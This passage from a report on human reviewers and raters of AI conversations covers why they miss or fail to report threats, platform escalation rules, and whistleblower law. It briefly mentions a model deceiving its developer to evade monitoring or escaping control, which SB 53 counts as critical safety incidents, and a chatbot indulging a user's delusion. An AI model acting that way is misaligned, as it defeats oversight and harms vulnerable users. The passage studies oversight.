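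The best evidence from real work comes from Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*. Over nine months, they slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal workload of 14 radiologists at a hospital. Even with these additions, only about 1% of the mammograms showed cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the inserted cancers. When six of them later read all 100 cases in a laboratory, where half showed cancer, they missed 12%. Of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, seven were found by all six readers in the laboratory, and each of the other eight was found by at least one.

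The two settings differed in prevalence, but the radiologists also knew in the laboratory that they were taking part in a study. Evans and colleagues argue that the radiologists should have been more motivated in the clinic, where the patients seemed real, so low motivation is unlikely to explain the extra misses. False alarms were somewhat less common in the clinic, at 20% compared with 27% in the laboratory, but this difference could be due to chance.

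These results apply most directly to policy reviewers, who are supposed to look for threats, though threats should be more common in their queue than in a sample of ordinary chats because software flags the chats they review. A rater has both disadvantages, since threats are rare in the sample and the form doesn't mention them. At 15 minutes per task, a rater completes 32 in an eight-hour day. If one conversation in 1,000 (an invented figure) contained a serious threat, the rater would see one about every six weeks.

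Rewards can partly offset the effect of rarity. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, people found rare targets faster and more accurately when the rewards for different targets were unequal than when they were equal, but prevalence had the stronger influence when it conflicted with reward. A bonus for upheld reports might therefore help reviewers notice threats as well as encourage them to report, but it probably wouldn't make up for how rarely threats appear.

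Other attempts to reduce the effect have had little success. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven manipulations that Wolfe and colleagues tried, including slowing people down and having them search in pairs. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback led people to find more rare targets, and they also increased false alarms.

### From pictures to text

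The effects might be smaller in text than in images, at least in the parts of a conversation that the rater has to use. The basketball viewers could ignore a whole team, but a rater who has to summarise a user's request can't ignore what the user wrote. The rater can still skim, much as someone can stop searching a scan early, but skimming is riskier when the form asks for a summary.

In *Don't blink*, Kates, Perche and colleagues (2021) gave 90 doctors four written radiology reports and three minutes for each. The doctors had to describe any abnormalities, grade them and suggest the patient's next steps. One report contained a sentence that didn't belong there. For 46 doctors it was a normal eye examination result, and for the other 44 it was a line from the television series *Doctor Who* warning the reader not to blink. The medical sentence was noticed by 10 of the 46 doctors who were given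 it, and the television line by 33 of the 44.

This seems to contradict the basketball experiment, where people were more likely to notice the gorilla if it matched the team they were watching. The difference may be that those viewers were ignoring one colour, which made them more likely to notice a gorilla of the other. The doctors had to read everything, and a sentence in familiar medical language gave them less reason to stop. If so, a threat against a former wife would be easier to overlook in a chat about a message to her than in one about a cake recipe.

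Most of the doctors who noticed the sentence underlined, circled or repeated it. One wrote "ha, ha, ha" and drew a smiley face. Only one said they would contact the radiology department. This suggests that people can notice far more than they report, but it is a poor estimate of how often they would report a real danger. The sentences were harmless, the doctors were at a teaching conference, and nobody had asked them what they would do about an error in the text. Some may also have noticed the sentence without writing anything down, so the figures for noticing may be too low.

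A more basic problem is that people may not read the text at all. In *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), participants recruited through Prolific, a platform for online studies, compared pairs of group conversations and chose the one that humans had written. The researchers suspected that participants did not always read the comments carefully, and 20% had failed an attention test in the pilot. The participants were short-term and had no reviewer training or audits, so the failure rate may be lower among professional raters. The experiment also tested participants only on their assigned task.

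A similar design could test whether people notice things outside their task. Researchers could add a threat to some conversations, have participants rate the writing, and give them a free comment box. Afterwards, following Nartker and colleagues, they could ask which of two threats each of those conversations had contained. If people who hadn't mentioned a threat chose the right one much more often than chance, some of them must have taken it in without reporting it. If they did no better than chance, inattention would be the more likely explanation.

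### Paying for quantity in factories

*Testing the Theory of Multitasking* (Hong, Hossain and colleagues, 2015) tested the multitask model on 126 workers at five factories in Fujian, China. The workers packed or assembled clocks, alarms and parts for GPS devices. Their employers recorded how much each worker produced, but inspected no more than 5% of the items and did not trace defects to individuals.

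In one round of the experiment, usually lasting a day, workers could earn a bonus for every item above an hourly target. In another, they received only a letter encouraging them to work hard. The order of the rounds was random. Inspectors hired by the researchers secretly checked every item. Compared with the letter alone, the bonus raised output by about 16% and the defect rate by about 72%.

The bonus raised output by 29% and defects by 97% among workers normally paid a flat hourly wage. Output rose by less than 4% among those already paid by the item, and their defects did not increase significantly. The published version, Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2018), also found a significant loss of quality only among workers on flat pay.

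Hong and colleagues speculate that workers paid by the item were already producing about as much as they could. If that is right, a speed bonus would do more damage among reviewers paid by the hour than among those paid by the item, who may already have stopped doing unpaid extra work. But the researchers did not assign the basic pay schemes at random, and other differences between the factories could explain the contrast.

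The large percentage increases also started from a very low level. Defects averaged 0.9% of all possible errors before the experiment, 1.2% with the letter and 1.6% with the bonus. Workers who believed that nobody was checking them still avoided more than 98% of possible errors, whereas in the simplest multitask model unpaid effort falls to zero. Reporting may be more vulnerable than clock quality, though, because a worker can't pack a clock without handling it, but a reviewer can finish a rating without reporting anything. The experiment is therefore evidence about how much care people take, which affects what they notice, and only indirect evidence about whether they would stop to write a report.

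Other field experiments have found little or no loss of quality. Hossain and List had earlier offered bonuses in one of the same factories, for tasks where managers could observe quality, and found no trade-off between output and quality. In Kenya and India, paying teachers for pupils' results improved those results without harming unrewarded outcomes. The teacher results fit poorly with the model, which was motivated by the worry that such pay would harm those outcomes.

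In the null result closest to reviewing, Chetty, Saez and Sandor paid an academic journal's referees, the experts who assess submitted papers, for meeting a deadline. The referees worked much faster and their recommendations to the editor were no worse, but their reports to the papers' authors became slightly shorter. Hong and colleagues point out that referees are anonymous to authors but not to editors, so they may have saved effort where it could not hurt their reputation. A threat that a rater passes over is even harder to notice than a thin report.

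## What company rules and laws allow reviewers to report

When a reviewer notices a threat, company instructions determine whether she can act on it herself, has to pass it on, or can do neither. The law determines what her employer may do to her if she tells someone the company didn't want told.

### Rules that front-line reviewers may not apply

Social media platforms have been writing such instructions for longer than chatbot companies have. Facebook's owner, Meta, set up an outside body called the Oversight Board to hear appeals against its decisions about posts. The Board publishes its reasoning and much of what Meta tells it, so Facebook's instructions are unusually well documented.

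Some of Meta's content rules are escalation-only, meaning only specialist staff may apply them. Meta generally treats its rule on veiled threats this way. The Oversight Board's *Knin cartoon* (2022) quotes that rule, which covers "coded statements where the method of violence or harm is not clearly articulated" and requires "additional context to enforce". A front-line reviewer who sees only one post rarely has that context. The man who told a chatbot that he would go round to his former wife's house and make her sorry never said how. If he had posted this on Facebook, a front-line reviewer might have had to leave the decision to a specialist.

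Front-line reviewers at Meta apply the letter of each policy and do not evaluate intent. Specialists may consider intent and context, and can also make a "spirit of the policy" decision to remove a post that a rule's stated purpose covers but its wording doesn't. Meta told the Board that it encouraged reviewers to escalate posts when in doubt. It also wanted them to escalate "trending content", meaning repetitive material with some potential for harm.

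An escalation-only rule therefore affects a post in the ordinary queue only if a reviewer suspects that the post breaks a rule she isn't allowed to apply. She gets little practice at this. If auditors score her against the front-line guidelines, they may even count clearing a veiled threat as correct.

### Forty decisions on one cartoon

In December 2021, a Facebook page that called itself a Croatian news portal posted a two-minute cartoon, edited from Disney's *The Pied Piper*, in which rats overran the Croatian city of Knin instead of Hamelin. The rats wanted a "pure rat country" and harassed the residents until a piper herded the rats into a tractor and they "disappeared forever from these lands". Knin had been the capital of a breakaway Serb state during the war of the 1990s. Croatian forces retook it in 1995, and some Serbs fled on tractors.

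The video had more than 380,000 views. Users reported it 397 times, including 362 times for hate speech. Human reviewers, all Croatian speakers, made about 40 decisions on the post. They found no violation each time, and none of them escalated it. After a certain number of these decisions, an automated system began rejecting new reports without human review.

Meta's hate speech policy prohibited comparing ethnic groups to animals that people regard as inferior, and its internal guidelines specifically mentioned vermin. But the video never named the Serbs. When the Board selected the case for full review in January 2022, Meta's policy team looked at the post again, decided that it broke the spirit of the policy but not its wording, and removed it. While drafting its explanation for the Board, Meta concluded instead that the wording had covered implicit references all along and that every earlier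 review had been wrong.

The reviewers probably understood the cartoon. They spoke the language, and the Oversight Board notes that comments and user reports showed the reference was obvious to viewers. The failure seems to have come at the second step, when the reviewers decided that an implied comparison didn't count. If they were sure of that decision, an instruction to escalate when in doubt would not have led them to escalate.

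A simple calculation suggests that the reviewers' mistakes had a common cause. Suppose each of the 40 decisions had an independent 10% chance of ending in removal or escalation. The chance of 40 misses in a row would be

0.9⁴⁰ ≈ 0.015

or about 1 in 68. For such a run to be as likely as not, the chance for each decision would have to be below 2%. This exaggerates the case a little, because the Board picks posts that Meta handled badly, and one reviewer may have made several of the decisions. But a shared instruction is still a much better explanation than 40 separate lapses, and the Board reached the same view. If it is right, sending the post to another 40 reviewers with the same instruction would have made little difference.

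The Board called the lack of escalation "a systemic breakdown" and suggested two causes. Meta had not given reviewers a clear threshold for when a post was trending. The automated system may also have made a trending post harder to recognise, because it stopped the post from coming back to reviewers. The Board urged Meta to publish more about how it escalates posts, and to study whether reviewers needed more ways to escalate them.

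The Board made these suggestions in its reasoning, not in its two formal recommendations, which Meta must answer but need not follow. One recommendation was to tell users when Meta reverses a decision on something they reported. The other was to make clear to reviewers that implicit references to protected groups count. That clarification would help reviewers with the next cartoon of this kind, much as the list of possible findings helped the radiologists in Williams's second study, but not with a danger that no policy mentions.

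Meta has rewritten its hate speech policy since 2022, so the case is better evidence of how reviewers respond to narrow instructions than of Meta's current instructions. Looking for hate speech was also part of these reviewers' job. Someone rating the tone of a chatbot's replies would have had even less reason to escalate the cartoon.

### Google's raters and questions outside their expertise

A company can also change which tasks its reviewers skip. Google once told raters at GlobalLogic, a vendor owned by Hitachi, to skip a task if they lacked "critical expertise (e.g. coding, math)", according to Android Authority. Techzine's *Google's Gemini terms force contractors to review AI responses* gives the example of a rater without a scientific background who could decline a specialised cardiology question.

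In December 2024, the news site TechCrunch reported that Google had stopped letting raters skip prompts because they lacked knowledge of the field. Raters now had to rate the parts they understood and add a note that they lacked that knowledge. Kowatek's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini’s AI answers* lists two remaining grounds for skipping a prompt: a large part of the information was missing, or the content was harmful. Google responded that its raters do many kinds of work for several of its products. Google may have revised the guidelines since.

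The change gave raters more to read but added nothing to the list of things they judge. Whether it made dangerous answers more likely to be missed depends on how many of the skipped prompts used to reach an expert and how many dropped out of the sample. Suppose an expert catches 80% of the dangerous mistakes in answers about cardiology and a layperson catches 20% (both figures are invented). If more than a quarter of the skipped prompts used to reach an expert, the old rule caught more mistakes, because 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2. If fewer did, the new rule catches more.

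The note also shows that a rating form can hold remarks as well as ratings. A rater could use the same space to write that an answer about heart medication looked dangerous. That would help a patient only if someone read the notes soon enough and with the patient in mind. A team that uses them only to discount unreliable ratings would miss the warning.

Raters may also skip a prompt because it contains harmful content, and doing so reports that they noticed a problem. If Google sends those prompts to a specialist, skipping is a simple form of escalation. If it only gives the rater another prompt, the rule spares her further distress, but nobody follows up on what she noticed.

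### Why companies keep the task narrow

Meta told the Oversight Board that it had front-line reviewers apply the letter of the policy to avoid subjectivity and achieve consistency. This is reasonable, because two people who post the same joke should get the same treatment, and they won't if one reviewer guesses at the poster's motives and another doesn't. Clear rules also help an auditor tell a careless reviewer from one who merely holds different opinions.

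The reviewers of the Knin cartoon were almost perfectly consistent, however, and Meta finally concluded that they were wrong every time. The argument is also a good reason to limit who may remove a post or close an account, but a much weaker reason to limit who may ask a specialist to review one, because the specialists would still decide every case by the same standard. Different reviewers would refer different things, so some users would get a second review that others didn't, but for most of them the only consequence would be that one more employee had read the post.

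Privacy matters more with chatbots, because people tell them things they would never post. Google and OpenAI remove identifying information before rating, so they could act on a rater's report only if they kept a link between the conversation and the account. Keeping such links for rare emergencies could expose everyone else in the sample. People might also stop confiding in a chatbot, including some in despair who had told nobody else, if they thought a stranger rating its replies could report them.

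But the rater has already read the conversation, so staying silent doesn't restore the user's privacy. A report adds perhaps one or two readers at a company that already holds the user's account details. A safety team could first judge the text without a name and look up the account only if the danger seemed real. The privacy argument is therefore strongest against reports of embarrassing or mildly illegal conduct, such as an affair or a little cannabis use, and weakest when a third person is in danger, since the man's former wife never agreed to bear that risk to protect his privacy.

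Narrow tasks can also protect the reviewers. If software sorts conversations into queues, a company can reserve violent or sexual material for people who have agreed to read it and had some preparation. Asking every rater to look out for danger would make them read passages they might otherwise skim, and would probably upset more of them.

This is a reason not to make raters search for disturbing material, but it doesn't explain why a rater who comes across a threat by accident should have no way to report it. She has already had the unpleasant experience of reading it, and reporting it takes another ten minutes with the same text. She may find it easier to move on if she can hand the problem to someone else.

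The risk of false reports is the strongest reason for a narrow remit. Suppose raters read 100,000 conversations, 100 of which contain something serious. They report half of the serious ones and mistakenly report 1% of the rest. This produces 50 correct reports and 999 false ones, so only about one report in 21 concerns a real danger. False reports dominate because harmless conversations outnumber serious ones by almost a thousand to one.

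Whether this is acceptable depends on what happens after a report. At ten minutes each, a specialist needs about 175 hours to read all the reports, or three and a half hours for each serious case. At $60 an hour, each serious case costs $210 to find, which seems cheap if even a few of these cases would otherwise end in violence. But a wider remit would do far too much harm if every report sent the police to someone's home. OpenAI refers cases to the police only when the risk is imminent and credible. A wider remit is therefore easier to justify when a trained specialist reviews each report before anything happens to the user, and has enough time to read them all.

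Individually, most of these reasons support restricting what reviewers search for or decide more than what they pass on. But the cheapest way for a company to satisfy all of them at once is to give reviewers a short form and no other reporting option. The company can still sincerely describe the result as consistent and private.

### Whom California's law protects

When a company gives reviewers no reporting channel, or ignores the one it has, a reviewer may consider reporting outside the company. California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, was an early test of how the law would help such a reviewer. It regulates companies that train very large AI models and includes a chapter on whistleblowers.

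The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) protects a "covered employee", defined as "an employee responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". The definition doesn't mention contractors or specify whose employee the person must be, so a lawyer might argue that it includes a safety reviewer employed by a vendor. But the chapter's duties fall on the developer, which must, for instance, post notices of these rights in any workplace it maintains. The more natural reading is that the law protects the developer's own staff.

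Even the developer's own staff would not qualify for legal protection if their job were to rate the style of replies, because they aren't responsible for critical safety incidents. Such a narrow job also makes a rater less likely to report a problem in the first place. An employee on the safety team who spots the same problem is legally protected, and reporting it is part of her job.

The law also allows people to report only certain things. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the developer has broken the law's transparency rules or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" arising from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have done one of a few things, such as giving expert-level help with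 a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. Neither the man's threat against his former wife nor the chatbot's offer to decode the messages in the woman's television comes near this threshold.

A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring can be a critical safety incident if it happens outside a test and materially increases catastrophic risk, but a chatbot deceiving its user is not one. Human reviewers could plausibly be the first to see signs of developer deception in ordinary conversations. However, they would need to recognise those signs, and most of them work from a form about helpfulness and tone.

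A developer that discovers a critical safety incident must report it to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Both periods begin when the developer discovers the incident. If a reviewer at a vendor notices an incident but has no way to pass it on, the developer may therefore have no deadline to meet, which an unscrupulous company could see as an advantage.

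The Office of Emergency Services must also accept reports from members of the public, so a reviewer can submit one that way. The office must review developers' reports but only "may" review those from the public. A rater who used this route would not have the protection that the chapter gives to covered employees.

Employees outside the definition keep their rights under an older section of California's Labor Code, which protects people who report violations of the law. A vendor's employee who learned that a developer had lied about its safety procedures might be able to rely on that section. An employee who reported a dangerous conversation would have a harder time, because the conversation may be alarming even if no one broke the law.

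*California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the narrow eligibility to late amendments to the bill. From January 2027, the state's attorney general must publish an annual summary of reports by covered employees. This summary will be one of the few public records of staff reports at AI companies, but by design it will show little about raters.

### How the European Union treats contractors

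The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 protects a much wider group of people. Article 4 covers the self-employed and people who work under the supervision of contractors, subcontractors and suppliers, as long as they learned of the breach through their work. A rater employed by a vendor could qualify, as could a freelancer who rates replies through an online platform. Article 19 treats early cancellation of a contract for services as retaliation, which matters to self-employed people because they can't be dismissed as employees can.

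Article 87 of the EU's AI Act applies the EU's whistleblower directive to reports of breaches of the act. A reviewer can report a breach to the authorities without first reporting it to the company. The directive also protects her from liability for breaking a confidentiality agreement if she had reasonable grounds to think the report was necessary to reveal the breach.

Under Article 8 of the directive, companies with at least 50 workers must set up an internal reporting channel for their own workers. They may open it to contractors and suppliers' staff, but they don't have to. So the directive would protect a vendor's rater who reported a breach to a regulator, but the AI company could lawfully exclude her from its internal channel.

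The directive concerns breaches of the law, and much of what a reviewer might want to report isn't a breach. The man who threatens his former wife may be committing a crime, but his threats don't put the chatbot company in breach of the AI Act. The woman's case is closer, because the act bans some systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities and cause them significant harm, but a chatbot that goes along with a delusion is far from an obvious example. Each member state has also put the directive into its national law, and it is doubtful how much these laws would help a rater in Nairobi who works for a Kenyan vendor.

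### The bill in Congress

The United States has no general whistleblower law for private companies. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, explain that federal protections for private-sector workers mostly apply to particular kinds of wrongdoing and usually don't cover warnings about AI. Most state laws protect only reports of legal violations.

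The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) would fill part of this gap. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 with co-sponsors from both parties. His office later announced that 22 groups had written to the chairman of the responsible committee to support the bill. As of June 2026, the latest action on the bill was still its referral to that committee, according to LegisLetter's tracking page, *S. 1792*. That month, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress regards as essential to pass. In August, Sayidali and colleagues were still urging changes to both proposals.

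Unlike California's law, the bill explicitly covers independent contractors and former contractors, whatever their job. It would protect them for reporting a violation of federal law related to AI, a security lapse that could let someone steal an advanced system, or a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. They could report to a regulator, the attorney general, a law enforcement agency or Congress.

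The bill defines an employer as whoever pays the person for the work, so the employer of a vendor's rater is the vendor. It protects internal reports only if they go to a supervisor at the employer or to someone else there with the authority to deal with the problem. As worded, the bill would protect a rater who wrote to a member of Congress but not one who wrote directly to the AI company's safety team, even though that team could probably do the most to help.

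This may encourage raters to report to their vendor first, which is sensible if the vendor passes reports on. But the ESMOR case suggests that a contractor sometimes has its own reasons to hide problems from its client. The bill would forbid the vendor from punishing a rater for her report but would not require the vendor to forward it.

The AI company could also ask the vendor to take her off the project after her report reaches Congress. If the vendor complied, she might have a claim against it, because the bill forbids employers to retaliate "directly or indirectly". But the AI company would probably not count as her employer. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, identify the same gap for researchers at outside organisations that test AI models. They propose protecting anyone who has access to a non-public AI system or related safety information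 under a written agreement, and counting any entity as an employer if its contract lets it influence the person's work.

Their proposal concerns testers, and it is less certain whether it would cover raters. Users' conversations with a public AI system aren't a non-public system, but they could count as safety-relevant information, at least when they contain a threat. The second change would matter more to raters, because an AI company clearly influences their work when it writes their guidelines and sets their targets.

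Gitau and colleagues can point to precedents. After the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act protected people who reported fraud at listed companies. The US Labor Department read it narrowly and dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 complaints, many because the person worked for a private subsidiary. Congress then extended the law to subsidiaries, and in 2014 the Supreme Court held in *Lawson v. FMR LLC* that it also covered contractors' employees. Another law protects employees of federal contractors and subcontractors who report wrongdoing. American law has repeatedly been extended to people who work for a subsidiary or contractor, but usually only after a narrower version had left some of them unprotected.

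The bill's wording on danger creates another problem for reviewers. Gitau and colleagues object that a whistleblower would have to show both the danger and a failure to respond appropriately, and that an employer could point to almost any response as adequate. The requirement is especially awkward for a reviewer who is the first to notice a danger. Until she reports it, nobody else at the company knows about it, so nobody has failed to respond. A strict court might protect her second report but not her first. A more generous court might protect both, because the bill asks only for a reasonable belief.

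The remedies would suit a permanent employee better than a temporary rater. Someone who wins her case would get her job back, twice her lost pay with interest, and her legal costs. Suppose a rater earns $50 an hour for 20 hours a week and loses the last six weeks of a three-month project. She loses $6,000 in pay, which the law would double to $12,000. But she must first complain to the Labor Department and can go to court only if it hasn't reached a final decision within 180 days. By then the project would have ended, so getting her place back would be worthless. If the vendor never offered her another project, she would also have to prove that her report contributed to that.

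### Confidentiality agreements and internal channels

Many people in the industry have signed agreements not to talk about their work. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in a public letter that broad confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns". Sayidali and colleagues recount that one of them, the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, had risked nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign an agreement never to criticise OpenAI. The company backed down after press coverage.

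Raters have no shares to lose, so a company has less to threaten them with, but they are also less likely to attract the sympathetic coverage that helped Kokotajlo. Keeping users' conversations confidential is easier to defend than banning criticism. A company would be right to stop reviewers from freely showing chats to journalists, because that would put users at risk.

SB 53 forbids developers to make contracts that stop covered employees from making protected reports, but it gives raters at vendors no comparable protection. Under the federal bill, no contract could take away a person's rights, and an agreement to settle disputes by private arbitration could not keep her out of court. Gitau and colleagues want the bill to also forbid employers to discourage reports, as a rule of the US financial regulator does. The difference matters because someone who believes her contract forbids a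 report may never make it, and so never learn that a court would have refused to enforce the contract.

An agreement of this kind might even deter reviewers from reporting to the AI company itself. A vendor's contract could forbid them to share what they read with any third party, or require them to take every question to a project manager. Such terms would probably be meant to prevent leaks, but a rater who reads the man's message about his former wife could still wonder whether the AI company's safety team counts as a third party. If she guesses wrong, she might lose her place on the project.

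An AI company's internal reporting policy could settle whether a vendor's reviewer may report a threat, but the law lets the company decide whether to include her in it. SB 53 requires the largest developers, those with revenue above $500 million a year, to offer covered employees an anonymous reporting channel. The company must send people who use it monthly updates on the investigation and share the reports with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. A developer may also open the channel to its vendors' reviewers, which would give many of them a direct route to people who could act. However, the channel is meant for catastrophes, and its staff might not know what to do with a threat against one woman.

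## Fieldwork among outsourced moderators and data workers

Contracts and guidelines describe how companies want the work done. To learn how people actually do it, researchers have interviewed moderators and data workers (people who label AI training material or rate AI output), watched their screens and sometimes done the tasks themselves.

The fieldwork offers three explanations of why something serious might go unreported. Workers may not see that anything is wrong. They may see it but defer to the client's idea of what counts as a problem. Or they may raise it with the vendor, which doesn't pass it on to the client. Better training might help workers who don't see a problem, but it would do little for those whose manager keeps their concerns from the client.

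### Moderators far from the people who write the rules

Sarah Roberts began researching her book *Behind the Screen* (2019) in 2010, according to UCLA, her university. She interviewed contract moderators at a large American platform she calls MegaTech. Jacobin's *The Internet's Invisible Cleanup Crew* (2019) describes her meeting with a group of moderators in a coffee shop in Quezon City in the Philippines. According to the book-summary service getAbstract, an outside firm hired and managed MegaTech's moderators, but the policies they applied came from Silicon Valley.

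One of the MegaTech moderators, Max Breen, watched a great deal of violent footage during the Arab Spring. According to LSE's *Book Review* (2019), decisions about whether such videos could stay up usually followed current US foreign policy. Breen's job was to check videos for violence, pornography, harassment and hate speech, not to look for political patterns in his client's decisions. The review suggests that he noticed the pattern anyway. If so, his narrow task kept him from making the decisions but didn't stop him from seeing the pattern in them.

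Roberts's interviews also suggest why a client might not want moderators to use their own judgement. MegaTech sent some of its work on pornography and spam to India, where a moderator might remove an American family's beach photo because the people in it wore bikinis. Several interviewees complained about the Indian moderators' work, and Oxford Internet Institute (2019) quotes them calling the cultural difference "such a disaster". Their complaints may have been unfair, but a client who hears them has a reason to write more detailed rules.

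*Who moderates my social media?* (Ahmad, 2023) draws on 35 interviews conducted in India from January to April 2019. Nine were with moderators, six with managers at vendors, and most of the others with trade unions and civil society groups. Under the contracts Ahmad describes, the platform writes the content policies and handles training, while the vendor deals with wages, leave and conflicts at work. The two companies measure the service by the number of items moderated and the time taken.

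Under this arrangement, a vendor's manager can settle a dispute about shifts but cannot fill a gap in the content rules. A moderator who finds a gap depends on the manager to report it to the platform, and reporting it would not improve either of the two measures in the contract.

Moderators sign agreements not to reveal anything about the client or the work to third parties. Ahmad and Krzywdzinski note in *Moderating in Obscurity* (2022) that Indian vendors give moderators job titles such as "system analyst" or "process executive", which makes these workers hard to find, even for researchers.

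### Labels that look obvious

The best evidence of workers who saw no problem comes from a small company in Sofia. In *Between Subjectivity and Imposition*, Miceli, Schuessler and Yang (2020) studied two firms that label images for AI developers. In June 2019 they visited the firm in Buenos Aires, which had about 200 data workers. In July they visited the one in Sofia, which had about 60 freelancers who were refugees and migrants from the Middle East. They also interviewed managers at other vendors and staff at a Berlin company that buys labelled images. The study included 24 interviews in total.

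One project in Sofia was for a facial recognition system for mobile phones. The annotators sorted faces in photos by sex, age group and one of seven ethnic categories, such as "Caucasian" or "Latino". A researcher asked Ali, who managed the project, how anyone could tell whether a woman was over 65. He zoomed in on the skin around her eyes and said everything was clear. None of the annotators had asked him any questions about the project.

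Ali hadn't asked many questions either. On another project, his team outlined the damage in photos of cars for a Spanish client, and he didn't know why the client wanted this. The instructions contained all he needed to finish the task, but someone who doesn't know what a label is for can't easily tell when a mistake in it would be dangerous.

It is hard to be sure that the annotators in Sofia saw nothing wrong. Many spoke limited English, the language of the interviews, and the company's founder had helped choose who took part, so some may have had doubts that they couldn't express or didn't want to share with a visitor. Nartker's experiments with flashed shapes showed that people sometimes see things they don't mention.

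### What would the client want?

Deference to the client is much easier to find. In Buenos Aires, a potential client asked the company to count vehicles in video footage of a petrol station and left the team to invent the categories. The annotators proposed pick-ups and SUVs, and the team discussed whether ambulances needed their own category. But several of them worried about not knowing what the client expected. The analyst responsible for quality said they tried to guess what the client would value most.

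Elisabeth, who checked other annotators' labels, recalled being certain of her interpretation on an earlier project until the client rejected it. She concluded that she had "been wrong all along". If chatbot raters think the same way, adding an open comment box to their form may not be enough. They might fill it with remarks they expect the client to find useful, such as a complaint about a reply's length, and leave out a threat the user made.

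Miceli and Posada (2022), in *The Data-Production Dispositif*, followed up this research with 55 interviews, 41 of them with workers, and an analysis of 210 instruction documents. Their fieldwork ran from 2019 to 2021. They studied a Buenos Aires company they call Alamo, apparently the same one as in the earlier study, since several interviewees have the same code names. Most of the Alamo workers said they would follow the client's opinion when unsure about a label, because the client knew what the product was for.

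Miceli and Posada also studied three online platforms that give short tasks to people in Venezuela. Mary Gray and Siddharth Suri called this kind of labour "ghost work" in their 2019 book of that name. The Social Science Research Council defines the term as the undervalued human labour behind the automation of websites and apps.

Platform workers sometimes disagreed with the client and complied anyway. Gonzalo labelled hate speech on a platform that Miceli and Posada call Workerhub. He said the client would not count a sentence like "kick the latinos out" as hateful, although a Latino would read it differently. If he labelled such sentences as he understood them, the client would mark his work as wrong.

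In another Workerhub task, workers judged whether images were racist. One image showed cartoon figures in Jewish skullcaps inside an oven. The client had told workers not to count this kind of hatred as racism, and the platform gave them no way to send feedback. If a worker recognised the image as antisemitic but gave the answer the client wanted, there was therefore no record that they had recognised it.

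Scoring can also discourage workers from reporting something that few others notice. Miceli and Posada describe platforms that compare each worker's answer with those of other workers and treat the most common one as correct. Suppose three workers read the same message and one of them recognises a veiled threat. Each of the other two independently has a 20% chance of recognising it. The chance that at least one of them agrees with her is

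1 − 0.8² = 0.36

so the platform would count her correct answer as a mistake 64% of the time. With five workers, at least two of the other four would have to agree with her, and the figure would rise to about 82%. Asking more people would make the score look more reliable while penalising the observant worker more often. Some of the workers' own guides to these tasks advise colleagues on how to stay with the majority.

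### Questions that stop at the vendor

Elisabeth said that an annotator in Buenos Aires who has a question brings it to someone like her, who checks the labels. A checker who can't answer it asks the team leader, who may ask the quality department, which may ask the client. If the checker, the team leader and the quality department could each answer half of the questions they received, only one in eight would reach the client.

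For most questions this is efficient, since a client doesn't want to hear about every ambulance. But a question moves up only until someone feels able to answer it. If a rater asked what to do about the man who threatens his former wife, a team leader might confidently and correctly reply that the form is about the quality of the chatbot's answer, and the threat would not be reported any further.

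Miceli and Posada found that workers' concerns at Alamo passed through several layers of management and hardly ever reached clients. Their clearest example is a project to train software to spot fake identity documents. Workers had to photograph their own documents and those of family members, and some were uneasy. The client had set up a secure system for the images, and workers signed consent forms. Even so, managers had to "convince them" that nobody would misuse the documents, without revealing too much about the client's plans, because the company had signed a confidentiality agreement. However, these workers were worried about their own privacy, and managers might respond differently to a threat to someone's life.

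In Sofia, the company's founder, Eva, considered the face-sorting project one of the company's most controversial. She thought it was important to raise moral questions about such work but expected that clients wouldn't want to spend time or money on them. Anna, an intern assessing the company's social impact, suspected that clients would prefer a vendor "that doesn't ask too many questions". If an annotator had objected to the categories, a manager might therefore have sympathized but still seen no point in telling the client.

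Workers on the Venezuelan platforms have no manager to persuade. Juan lost access to his Workerhub account and never found out why. He could have asked in the platform's chat channel, but he believed that "if you ask anything, you get banned". Because he never asked, his experience is evidence that he was afraid to ask, not that anyone blocked a question. A company that wants reports would have to address this fear even if it punished nobody.

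Managers in Hyderabad sometimes told moderators to leave up content that the moderators would rather have removed, such as animal killings, according to Privacy International's *Content moderators struggle with working conditions*, a summary of a 2023 Guardian article. The managers may have been applying the platform's policy correctly. But unless they also told the platform that its moderators objected, the platform would have had no reason to reconsider the policy.

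### Two clicks or four

More recent fieldwork in India points to time pressure, which none of the three explanations covers. Chatterjee, Gupta and Thomas (2025), in *To let content be or not be*, interviewed 16 moderators and watched some of them work over screen-share. Moderators routinely had around 1,500 items to judge in an eight-hour shift, according to the University of Queensland's *Judgement call* (2025). That leaves about 19 seconds per item.

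*Hard labour conditions of online moderators directly affect how well the internet is policed* (2025), an article by the researchers about their study, describes a 28-year-old who moderated audio for an Indian platform. She could end a live stream or remove a post in two steps, but making content less visible took four. To save time, she skipped items that the system had marked for reduced visibility. Impersonations and similar material often stayed up until another moderator dealt with them.

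This moderator didn't have time for the two extra steps. At 19 seconds per item, writing a ten-minute report would take her as long as judging about 31 items. The violation was of a recognised type, and she had the authority to act on it. No manager had stopped her, and she wasn't deferring to the client's categories, since the client wanted the content made less visible.

The same obstacle can also make moderators too strict. According to the University of Queensland, moderators on some platforms were more likely to remove problematic content because this was quicker than reducing its visibility.

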